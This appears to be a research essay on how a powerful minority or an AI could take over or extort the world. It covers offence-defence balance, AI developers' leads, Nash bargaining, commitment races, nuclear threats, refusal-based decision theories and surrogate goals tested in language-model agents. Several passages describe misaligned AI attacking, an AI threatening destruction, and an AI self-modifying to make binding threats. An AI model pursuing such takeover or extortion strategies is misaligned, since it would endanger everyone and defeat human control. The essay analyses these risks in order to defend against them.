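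In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) doubts that a leader could keep everyone else defenceless. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This is a good reply to scenarios in which only the attacker gets astonishing technology. But a country whose clean air and secure networks let it survive a surprise attack could still lose a long war to a rival that builds robots and drones much faster.

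### One undefended route

Pessimism about defensive AI predates Herd's essay. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argued that good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust good AGIs enough to give them the power they need, and the defenders may lack resources. He doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve this. The remaining options he saw were drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on a friendly AGI that humans could no longer correct.

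Byrnes was mainly worried about misaligned AI that attacks, for instance by provoking a nuclear war, before society has strengthened its defences. Herd finds this less likely than his own scenario because he expects alignment to mostly work and the first groups with AGI to avoid apocalyptic attacks. Both argue that defence is weak, but they differ about who would attack.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) adds that defensive AI would have to obey the law. Its owners are liable for what it does, and it might have no right to stop a dangerous system until that system broke a law. An attacker could take over other people's servers and hire helpers with stolen money. Defenders would also have advantages, including legal access to money, staff and public authorities, and the paper doesn't settle which side gains more.

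Its best-known claim is the "single domain theorem": if offence wins in even one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. This is true almost by definition, because "sufficient for takeover" means that the attacker needs nothing else. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether attackers must get past several defences in a row or can choose among several routes. If an attack must pass five independent layers that each stop half of all attacks, about 3% get through. If there are five separate routes to takeover and defenders block each with 90% probability, an attacker that can try them all succeeds 41% of the time.

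The analysis also estimates the balance in six domains. It describes these estimates as speculative.

| Domain | Estimated balance in 2025 | What attackers might gain from advanced AI | What defenders might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly favours offence | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection and countermeasures |
| Computer security | Moderately favours offence | Automated discovery and use of flaws | Automatic repairs and mathematically verified software |
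| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps favours offence | Propaganda on a huge scale | Verification and tools against manipulation |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to a person's weaknesses | AI advisers that detect manipulation |
| Physical defence | Depends on context | Better drones and new weapons | Surveillance, faster response and hardened infrastructure |
| Economic position | Uncertain | Resources from legal and illegal business | Occupying those niches first |

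Defenders seem weakest against biological attacks, but a pathogen kills people without giving the attacker control of what they leave behind. An attacker that needs workers, power stations and factories would have to replace them or coerce the survivors. Computer attacks can capture machines intact, but may leave armies and governments able to respond. Neither kind of attack is obviously enough for a takeover on its own, although an attacker could combine them.

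The balance between offence and defence can even reverse. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain how this might happen in computer security. If attacker and defender each find one flaw in a large system, they have probably found different ones, and the attack works. If both search so thoroughly that the defender finds and repairs nearly every flaw, the attack fails. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues more broadly that the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control an AI system, and that one system can favour offence in one domain and defence in another.

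### How large are the leads?

The lead between AI developers is the easiest to measure of the conditions for a decisive gamble. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days each open-weight model, which anyone can download, took to match an earlier score by proprietary models at the frontier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The gap in hacking ability looks wider. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the top open-weight model on a cybersecurity index matched the scores of proprietary models from six or seven months earlier.

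A three-month lag matters more when AI progresses faster. One measure of progress is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for the evaluator METR that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 93-day lead corresponds to a time horizon about 1.8 times as long, and a 177-day lead to one three times as long. These conversions are rough because Raschka used different tests.

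The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tests also favour work with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR, and its staff judged none of them useful. Designing a useful evaluation takes judgement that is hard to check, and secretly preparing a takeover would require a lot of that judgement too.

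Estimating the probability of takeover from these leads requires knowing how long attack and defence would take. With a 93-day lag, an attack that takes two months succeeds however quickly the follower can build a defence. An attack that takes a year succeeds only if the defence takes more than 272 days. Benchmark scores don't measure either of these times, how well an attacker could hide, or whether its victims could retaliate. Raschka's figures also describe how soon strong AI becomes available to everyone rather than the gap between the leading companies, so they matter for Herd's worry about proliferation.

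Some evidence suggests that leads could start to grow. METR found that Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was advancing at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

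Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the findings strongly support an earlier date for fully automated AI research, but only moderately support the idea that progress would then keep accelerating. Developers might still run short of computing power for experiments, and he considers runaway acceleration far from inevitable.

Faster progress widens a lead only if rivals don't speed up too. If a developer with a 93-day lead moved twice as fast as its follower for a year, the follower would end up about 15 months behind at its own pace. If both doubled their speed, the follower would reach the leader's old position in half the time. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag of open models at about 4.4 months and found that their time horizons were doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. On those figures,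 open models were catching up. But these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company that kept its best systems for its own research could pull ahead without changing the published gap.

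## Can a small group gain by threatening to destroy what everyone values?

A group that is far too weak to seize the world might still be able to wreck it, and could demand concessions in return for holding back. In Christiano's example, such a group makes up 1% of agents and demands half the world. How much it could gain depends on how much it can destroy and on whether others believe it would carry out the threat.

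### How a threat moves the bargain

Economists often analyse bargains with a model by the mathematician John Nash. The model starts from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no deal. Nash showed that a few plausible conditions, such as treating identical bargainers identically, single out one agreement. It is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the majority's share is x, the minority's is y, and the disagreement point is (a, b), the two sides choose x and y to maximise

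(x − a)(y − b), where x + y = 1.

Without a threat, both sides keep what they have if they fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (0.99, 0.01). Those shares add up to 1, so any deal that gave one side more would leave the other with less than it has now, and there is nothing to bargain over.

Suppose the minority has committed to destroying everything if talks fail. The disagreement point becomes (0, 0), and the two sides maximise x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one-half. The minority's share rises from 1% to 50%, although it has produced nothing and, if the threat works, never has to carry it out.

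A minority that can destroy less gains less from its threat. In this model, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal saves. If the minority can destroy a fraction t of everything, including the same fraction of its own holdings, its share under the deal is 0.01 + 0.49t. It would get 5.9% if it could destroy a tenth of the world, and 25.5% if it could destroy half.

The majority would gain nothing by copying the threat, even if people believed it, because disagreement would still leave both sides with nothing and the solution would still give each side half. This makes threats different from the private gambles that a majority can copy and pool.

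The even split also depends on the strong assumptions that the threat is binding and that both sides are rational and value resources in proportion to how much they hold. Nash's model favours the side that is less easily satisfied. If the majority values resources by the square root of its share, so that each extra unit matters less to it, while the minority values every unit equally, the minority gets two-thirds.

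The number of bargainers matters too, because the model gives a small bargainer the same weight as a large one. If two separate minorities can each destroy the world, the three parties get a third each. With nine such minorities, the majority keeps a tenth. But if the majority consists of 99 groups that bargain separately, and each can veto any deal, all one hundred parties get 1% and the minority gains nothing by its threat. It isn't obvious which way of counting is right. When Finnveden sorted Christiano's failures, he wrote that threats of this kind have "unpredictable outcomes". The figure of one-half is better understood as an illustration than as a forecast.

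### Would the minority carry it out?

If the majority refuses, the minority can either destroy the world and end up with nothing, or back down and keep its 1%. A minority that cares only about its share will back down. If the majority knows this, it will refuse.

The majority may not be sure, however, that the minority would carry out the threat after a refusal. If the probability is q, a risk-neutral majority, which cares only about its expected share, can expect 0.99(1 − q) from refusing and 0.50 from conceding. It should give up the 49 points only if q is above about 49.5%.

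Modest demands need much less credibility. A demand for 5 points succeeds if the majority thinks the chance of destruction is just over 5%, so a group whose threat most people doubt might still extract something.

The majority also has to believe that conceding will prevent the destruction. If it expects a 20% chance of destruction even after it concedes half, conceding is worth only 0.40, and q has to exceed about 60% for conceding to be the better choice. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about deterrence in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). According to *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a summary of the book, a threat of massive destruction works only if it comes with an implicit promise not to destroy an enemy who complies. Schelling also considered the danger that a side with too great a capacity for surprise attack would provoke the other into striking first.

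Thomas Schelling used an example to show why demands are harder to enforce than prohibitions. If I park my car across your path, you have to decide whether to crash into it. If you threaten to ram me unless I move, the decision to crash is still yours, and I may doubt that you will do it. To convince me, you would need to arrange things so that you can't avoid the collision. A minority that demands half the world is like the driver who threatens to ram.

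The minority could make its threat credible through a commitment it can't reverse, such as a machine that acts automatically unless the majority pays. It could also hand the decision to an agent, human or artificial, that would follow its instructions even when doing so had become pointless. Either method works only if the majority knows about it and believes that nobody can undo it.

Schelling's other solution was a threat that leaves something to chance. The minority starts a process that might get out of control, such as a military crisis, and lets the danger grow until somebody gives in, so it never has to choose destruction itself. The table shows the largest chance of destruction that each side would accept rather than back down, if the other side would then give way.

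| What the two sides value | Largest risk the minority would accept to get half | Largest risk the majority would accept to keep 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Each values only its own share | 98% | 49.5% |
| Each values the square root of its own share | 86% | 29% |
| Each values the other's resources at half the value of its own | 33% | 25% |
| Only the majority values the other's resources, at half the value of its own | 98% | 25% |

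The minority tolerates more risk than the majority in every row, because an even split would multiply the minority's holdings by 50 and only halve the majority's. The minority's advantage is greatest when the majority cares what happens to the minority but not the reverse.

One critic of the strategy-stealing assumption uses a small game to show that a generous player can lose this way even if no one makes a threat. Players A and B compete for a prize that at most one of them can win. Each values winning at 3 and both losing at 0. A values a win by B at 2, but B values a win by A at 0. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives the player who presses it a 60% chance of winning, with a 40% chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

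B would press the button if it got the chance, since pressing is worth 1.8 to it and passing only 1.5. A can foresee this and surrenders immediately, because surrendering is worth 2 to A, while pressing first is worth 1.8 and passing 1.2. B gets the prize and nobody takes any risk. If B were as generous as A, both would pass and each would have an even chance of getting the prize, whereas A would press first if it were as selfish as B.

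B needs no machine or delegate to make its behaviour credible, and neither does any other actor that would lose nothing by destroying the world, for instance because it regards a 1% share as no better than ruin. But the majority has no reason to make concessions to an actor that wants ruin and would cause it anyway. The people Dai and Christiano discussed, who want a barren universe, would therefore be dangerous but ineffective extortionists. The most effective extortionist would want a large share very much and care little about losing a small one.

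### The race to commit first

If binding threats pay, the other side has an equally good reason to bind itself never to give in. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that this can push intelligent agents to commit too early. He means agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they will give in to a credible threat unless they worry enough about their reputation.

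In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver must then swerve or crash. Each driver therefore wants to throw the wheel away first, but if both do it at once, they crash.

Kokotajlo's agents give way to whatever commitments they have learned about by the time they choose, so what matters isn't strictly who commits first in time. An agent that studies its rival carefully before committing may discover that the rival has already committed, and have to adapt. The agents would be better off collectively if they thought for longer, but each one gains by committing before it has thought much. This pressure may make even an advanced AI commit before it is wise enough to see obvious mistakes, which is Kokotajlo's reply to people who expect it to avoid them.

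He describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying severely. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another standard of fairness, under which each side gets the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Years later they meet and end up in all-out war.

The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose two systems divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The first can use all 100, but the second can use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, since each then has two-thirds of its maximum. If the first has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to Nash's, they demand about 117 units between them, even though each believes it is asking only for what is fair.

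People rarely make or carry out devastating threats, but Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might behave differently. He says an AI could bind itself by changing its own code, which humans can't do, and that some AI systems might be hard for victims to punish. Reputation might also restrain an AI less if it didn't expect to meet other powerful agents that would exploit weakness. He adds that brutal threats and costly fights happen among humans too, especially where no authority governs them. Still, he says he isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

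Nobody has found a fully convincing solution to commitment races. In April 2025, the essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence could escape such a race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and revised the claim, saying the proposal might still stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster. Another proposal would delay when any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see what the other has chosen and reconsider. Its designer acknowledged that this would create new races.

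Commitment races make the minority's threat less attractive than the Nash calculation suggests. A minority that commits to destruction gains only if the majority hasn't already committed to refusing its demands. If both have committed, the minority loses its 1% and everyone else loses the rest.

### What nuclear states have gained from threats

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical example of being able to destroy far more than one could hope to capture. *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argued that these weapons are unusually poor tools for compellence, Schelling's term for threats meant to make an opponent change its behaviour or give something up.

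The evidence comes from a dataset that Sechser compiled and that the later book chapter *Standoffs* describes. It contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states made a demand and threatened force if the target didn't comply. Counting each pair of challenger and target separately gives 242 cases. The dataset excludes demands by states already at war with their target. Most of the threats by nuclear-armed states didn't mention nuclear weapons.

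Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20% of the time and threats by other states 32% of the time, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book. Even against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear states succeeded only 16% of the time. But nuclear states succeeded just ten times overall, which implies about 50 attempts, so six more successes would have closed the gap. The data show no sign of a large nuclear advantage, but they are only weak evidence that nuclear weapons make threats less effective.

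Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation resembles the credibility problem above. Nuclear weapons can destroy a disputed city but can't capture it intact. Using them would also do enormous diplomatic and economic damage to the state that used them, and a state making demands rarely has enough at stake to justify that. Britain's nuclear arsenal didn't persuade Egypt to reopen the Suez Canal in 1956, and the American one didn't free the hostages in Tehran. In principle, leaders could move missiles forward or put forces on alert, creating a risk of war that they don't fully control. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that leaders often avoid doing this, even when it may mean political defeat, because they prefer to stay in control.

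Another study in the same journal issue, Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, points the other way. Kroenig found that states with nuclear superiority over their opponents were more likely to win crises, both among all states and among nuclear-armed states alone. On this view, a crisis is a contest in risk-taking, and the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take greater risks. CNAS (2014), an American think tank, discussed the two studies together.

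The studies measure different things. Kroenig used a database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its cases contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo. The database records this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Many studies of such data also count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, but the threat had failed, and the war began because Iraq rejected the ultimatum. These problems are good reasons to prefer Sechser's data for judging threats. Kroenig could still be right that nuclear superiority helps states in crises where nobody makes an explicit demand.

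Success rates have a deeper problem, because states choose what to demand. Suppose strong states demand 90% of a disputed territory and weak states demand 30%, and targets accept half of the demands in each group. The success rates are identical, but the strong states gain three times as much. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raised the related objections that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, and that the results may depend on which state the researchers label the challenger, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

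Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of the debate have neglected how states choose which crises to enter. If states can see a crisis coming, those that expect to lose stay out of it. The remaining crises are between well-matched opponents, so nuclear strength doesn't predict who wins. If a threat comes as a surprise, the target can't avoid the crisis, and a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded about 30% of the time.

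A sudden threat to destroy the world would count as a surprise, so the overall success rate may understate its chances of success. But every nuclear state in these studies had a population and a government to lose. The record is fairly reassuring about minorities with ordinary values, which would hesitate to carry out such a threat, but we can't infer much from it about an AI that doesn't mind destruction.

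### Could a small group ever destroy everything?

Christiano's example works only if the minority can destroy everything the two sides are competing for. A group that could only kill humans would come close to doing that from the majority's point of view, but the stars and planets would remain. If the group were an AI that could survive and use them, it would have no reason to settle for half, since carrying out the threat would leave it with everything. Bargaining theory would add little to an account of such a takeover.

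The extreme case is vacuum decay. Physicists don't know whether the vacuum of our universe is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a region could in theory drop to a lower one, either naturally or because somebody caused it. *Vacuum Decay* explains that the changed region would spread at nearly the speed of light, alter the effective laws of physics and destroy the accessible universe as we know it. The paper reports responses from twenty researchers to what its authors believe is the first structured survey of experts on the subject. Its organisers stress that the results have no bearing on the safety of existing or planned physics experiments.

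A commenter on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete put the chance that agents in our universe could cause vacuum decay at around 40%, based on what the best-informed people had told them. This informal estimate concerns the limits of technology and doesn't imply that anyone could do it soon.

The same commenter thought it about 80% likely that war in space would be defence-dominant, meaning that holding a resource is much easier than taking it. When another reader asked how this fit with the threat of vacuum decay, the commenter replied that "defence-dominant" applied to attackers who want the resources for themselves, whereas vacuum decay gives nobody any resources. A civilisation that is safe from conquest could therefore still be extorted by a tiny group.

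As with Herd's AGI owners, the danger would grow with the number of groups able to cause it. A possible motive other than extortion or hatred of life came up in the discussion under Carlsmith's talk. An actor that wanted to use its resources quickly might make its region short-lived so that more patient rivals would have less reason to fight over it. The first commenter agreed that this was possible in principle.

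## Can a majority refuse to give in to threats?

A majority that waits until it hears a binding threat must either give up half the world or lose all of it. If it had committed to refusing beforehand, and the minority knew this, the minority would have had no reason to make the threat. But a commitment to refuse can't deter people who would destroy the world anyway, and if somebody does carry out a threat, the majority loses everything.

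### When is refusal credible?

The minority in Christiano's example holds 1% of the world and demands half. The two sides' choices form a small tree, with the majority's final percentage first and the minority's second:

- The minority makes no threat: 99, 1.
- The minority threatens to destroy everything.
  - The majority concedes: 50, 50.
  - The majority refuses.
    - The minority backs down: 99, 1.
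    - The minority carries out the threat: 0, 0.

A minority that can still choose at the last step will back down, so the majority can credibly refuse without any special commitment.

Suppose instead that the minority has already built a machine that will destroy everything unless the majority pays. A single refusal would then sacrifice 50 points and prevent nothing. A policy of refusing can still work, because the minority may learn of it before building the machine. If the majority is certain to refuse, the minority would only lose its 1% by building it.

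But the minority has to be very sure that the majority will refuse. It gains by building the machine if it thinks the chance of a concession is above 2%, because a 2% chance of getting 50% is worth the same as the 1% it already has. An approaching election could be enough to raise its estimate above 2%. A group with more to lose is easier to deter. One that held 20% and demanded half would need a 40% chance of a concession.

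The majority loses 49 points if it concedes to a binding threat and 99 if it refuses. A policy of refusing is therefore better than a policy of conceding only if it prevents more than about half of the threats that would otherwise be made. If the minority wanted just 5 points, refusal would have to prevent about 95% of them. Refusal would not prevent any threats from people who want a barren universe, so the majority would have to take away their means of destruction instead.

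### Decision theories that refuse

A policy of refusal is hard to keep once the machine is running. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it causes, and at that stage conceding causes a better outcome than refusing. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes the standard view that it would sometimes be better to be irrational, and his first example is blackmail.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects this view. An agent following their theory considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave each possible answer, including how anyone who predicted that answer would respond. In Newcomb's problem, which they use as an example, you can take a closed box alone or take it along with a second box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected you to take that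 box alone. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in them. On Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000.

The same reasoning applies if the minority builds its machine only when it predicts a concession. If its predictions are 99% accurate, a majority disposed to concede would almost always face the threat and would lose 48.5 points on average, while one disposed to refuse would lose about 1. Refusal is the better disposition as long as the predictions are more than 67% accurate.

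*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing policies instead of acts. In its example, a blackmailer may deploy a computer virus. Someone designing an agent would want it to refuse to pay, and an agent that chooses the best policy will refuse even after it sees that the virus is active. Choosing policies instead of individual acts is one of the ideas behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent picks its policy before considering what it has observed.

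However, a threatener can reason in the same way. A commenter on the essay *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* pointed out that both sides have the same reason to ignore what the other does, which leads back to a commitment race. The commenter thought cooperation among targets might favour refusal, but other differences could favour threateners. I find this objection stronger than the theory's defenders allow.

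The 67% figure assumes that the minority's decision depends on its prediction. If the minority builds the machine without making a prediction, a majority that refuses loses everything. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how an agent should work out which events depend on its decision procedure. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* recommends conceding at random, just rarely enough that the threat doesn't benefit whoever makes it. Suppose two players are dividing 12 units and 6 each would be fair. If one demands 7, the other accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7, so the demand yields a little less than 6 on average. This wastes little when demands are only slightly unfair. Against the minority's machine, however, the majority would have to concede less than 2% of the time.

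### What counts as a threat?

A majority that refused every demand couldn't trade with anyone. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) asks how blackmail differs from a reasonable request for $50 in a negotiation, or from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95.

One test for a threat is whether the other side would do the same thing if it had no hope of influencing anyone. A commenter on the essay about giving in gave the example of a bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage. The bank does this to recover its money, so its warning isn't a threat in this sense. The minority, by contrast, would gain nothing by destroying its own 1%.

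The test gives awkward results elsewhere. It counts strikes as threats, since workers lose wages to influence their employer, yet many people consider strikes legitimate. It also counts the majority's own policy as a threat, since the majority would let the world end to influence the minority. A deeper problem, according to *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, is that refraining from harm looks just like doing a favour unless the parties agree on what would have happened by default.

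### Surrogate goals

Other proposals try to make failed threats less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld suggested one in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent adopts an extra goal that doesn't otherwise matter, in the hope that threateners will target it instead of the agent's other goals. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across should exist. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere, and although Alice may still pay, nobody dies if she refuses.

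Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements that would cost Bob's business $1,000. Bob's AI agent refuses 30% of the time, and the rival always carries out its threat after a refusal, so each threat costs Bob's business $300 on average through the advertisements. Bob now has the agent take a threat by the rival to burn $100 of its own money just as seriously. The rival can switch to this threat at the same cost and with the same chance of success. If it does, Bob's agent gives in as often as before, but a refusal no longer harms his business.

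In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally costly threat to burn money, and a pointless threat. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. A three-step method worked nearly as well. The model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into an ordinary one, and answered the translation without seeing the original.

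The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models tested included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. They could only give in or refuse, and the experiment didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the harmless threat.

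An owner can give an agent a surrogate goal to draw threats away from what the owner cares about, but there are several reasons a threatener might not target it. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that we learn what agents value by watching what they do. A surrogate goal isn't supposed to affect ordinary behaviour, so observers see little evidence that it is real. The threatener may also know that the original threat is easier to carry out. The target could respond by making the surrogate threat more attractive, but that would invite more threats. And once carrying out a refused threat no longer harms the owner, the owner has a reason to make the agent refuse more often. A threatener that expects this will go back to threatening what the owner cares about.

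In Christiano's example, the matching harmless threat would be for the minority to burn its own 1%, which is what it would lose by destroying the world. The majority would have to be as willing to give up half the world to prevent this as to prevent its own destruction. Any other group with 1% could then make the same demand, even if it had no means of destroying anything else. The majority could give in only to groups that had shown they could destroy the world, but that would reward groups for acquiring the means to do so.

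### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for improvements that are safe, meaning that the parties needn't predict how a conflict would turn out. In their example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a delegate who either demands it with an army or refrains. If both delegates demand it, the countries fight and each gets −3. If only one does, that delegate's country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both refrain, each country gets 1.

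The countries can instead agree to send no armies and to reward their delegates as if a clash of demands were still worth −3. The delegates face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, there is no war, and each country really gets 1.

Suppose each delegate makes the demand with probability 1/4, which is an equilibrium of this game. War would break out one time in sixteen, and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75. The agreement raises this to 1. The more aggressive the delegates are, the more wars the agreement prevents. Neither country needs to know in advance how aggressive the delegates are.

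Each country must be able to verify that the other has given its delegate the same kind of instructions. Otherwise, one could send an army against an undefended neighbour. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies agreements that rely on commitments the parties can check afterwards. Countries might also appoint more aggressive delegates once they know that a clash is harmless. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers agents that can renegotiate. It derives a bound on the payoffs the agents can secure and proves that renegotiation doesn't guarantee anything better.

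*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) allows players to pay each other or sell a bet to an outsider. In one version of Chicken, a crash leaves the two players with a combined −18, and every other outcome gives them 6. They agree that whenever they would have crashed, they will take a better outcome instead and pay the 24 points they save to whoever bought the bet. If each would have driven straight on with probability 1/6, the bet is worth two-thirds of a point, and selling it raises their expected total from 5⅓ to 6. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements much more common but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which one to adopt.

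A similar agreement could replace the minority's machine with a mock one. The delegates would bargain as though the danger were real, but a refusal would leave the majority with 99% instead of nothing. The majority's delegate would still give up half the world as often as before, so the agreement would prevent the destruction but not the extortion. A majority that could enforce the agreement might prefer to ban the machine.

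### How people respond to extortion

People often resist extortion even when they would gain more by giving in. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds against a computer program without telling them what their opponent was. Some faced an extortionate program, which rewarded cooperation but kept the larger share of the gains, and others faced a generous one. Against either program, a student would earn the most by always cooperating.

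The extortionate programs earned 19 to 21 cents a round, more than the students they played but less than the generous programs, which earned about 24. Students cooperated 34.2% of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7% of the time with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. When a student cooperated 10% less often with the more extortionate program, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9.

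In other experiments, extortion was profitable under some conditions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, reported the opposite of Hilbe's result. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had more power and could replace their partners. Among these players, extortioners earned 27.1 cents and the others earned 22.1. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only where it was part of an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Otherwise, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

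The results of these games suggest that people may refuse unfair demands even when no machine binds them to refuse. But the students could punish an extortioner in the next round, which is impossible after a threat to destroy the world. They were also giving up only a few cents, so we can't infer that they would risk their lives.

### Kidnapping and ransomware

Concessions can also encourage threats against other people. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that kidnappers' negotiating successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. These estimates come from historical records, so other differences between the countries may explain part of the increase.

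Despite its policy against concessions to kidnappers, the United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country. Sandler argued that there would have been more if it had paid, and that terrorists also kidnap for publicity. Refusal has less effect on kidnappers who want publicity, because they have a reason to act even if they expect no ransom.

More recent evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal an organisation's files and demand payment. According to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, the analysis firm Chainalysis found that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025. Yet claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, and the median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, so the criminals' total revenue barely changed. More refusals may not lead to fewer attacks when attacks are cheap and a few victims pay a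 lot.

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) also reports a record-low payment rate among the security firm's clients in the second quarter of 2026. When criminals had stolen data without encrypting it, 15% paid. One reason is that paying often doesn't protect victims. After police took down the LockBit gang in 2024, it emerged that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found that a much higher share of victims, 48%, paid when attackers had encrypted their data, which is close to the four-year average. The surveys cover different victims, so the fall in payments may be smaller than it appears in Chainalysis's figures.

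A legal ban on ransom payments would replace victims' separate decisions with a shared policy of refusal. Without a ban, a victim that refuses to pay bears all the resulting losses, while most of the benefit goes to future targets. Sophos found that 72% of state and local government victims paid, the highest rate of any sector, so a ban on payments by public bodies could matter if criminals believed that governments would enforce it. Even then, criminals might test the ban by attacking a few hospitals or councils to see whether they paid. A majority facing a threat to the whole world couldn't risk even one such test.

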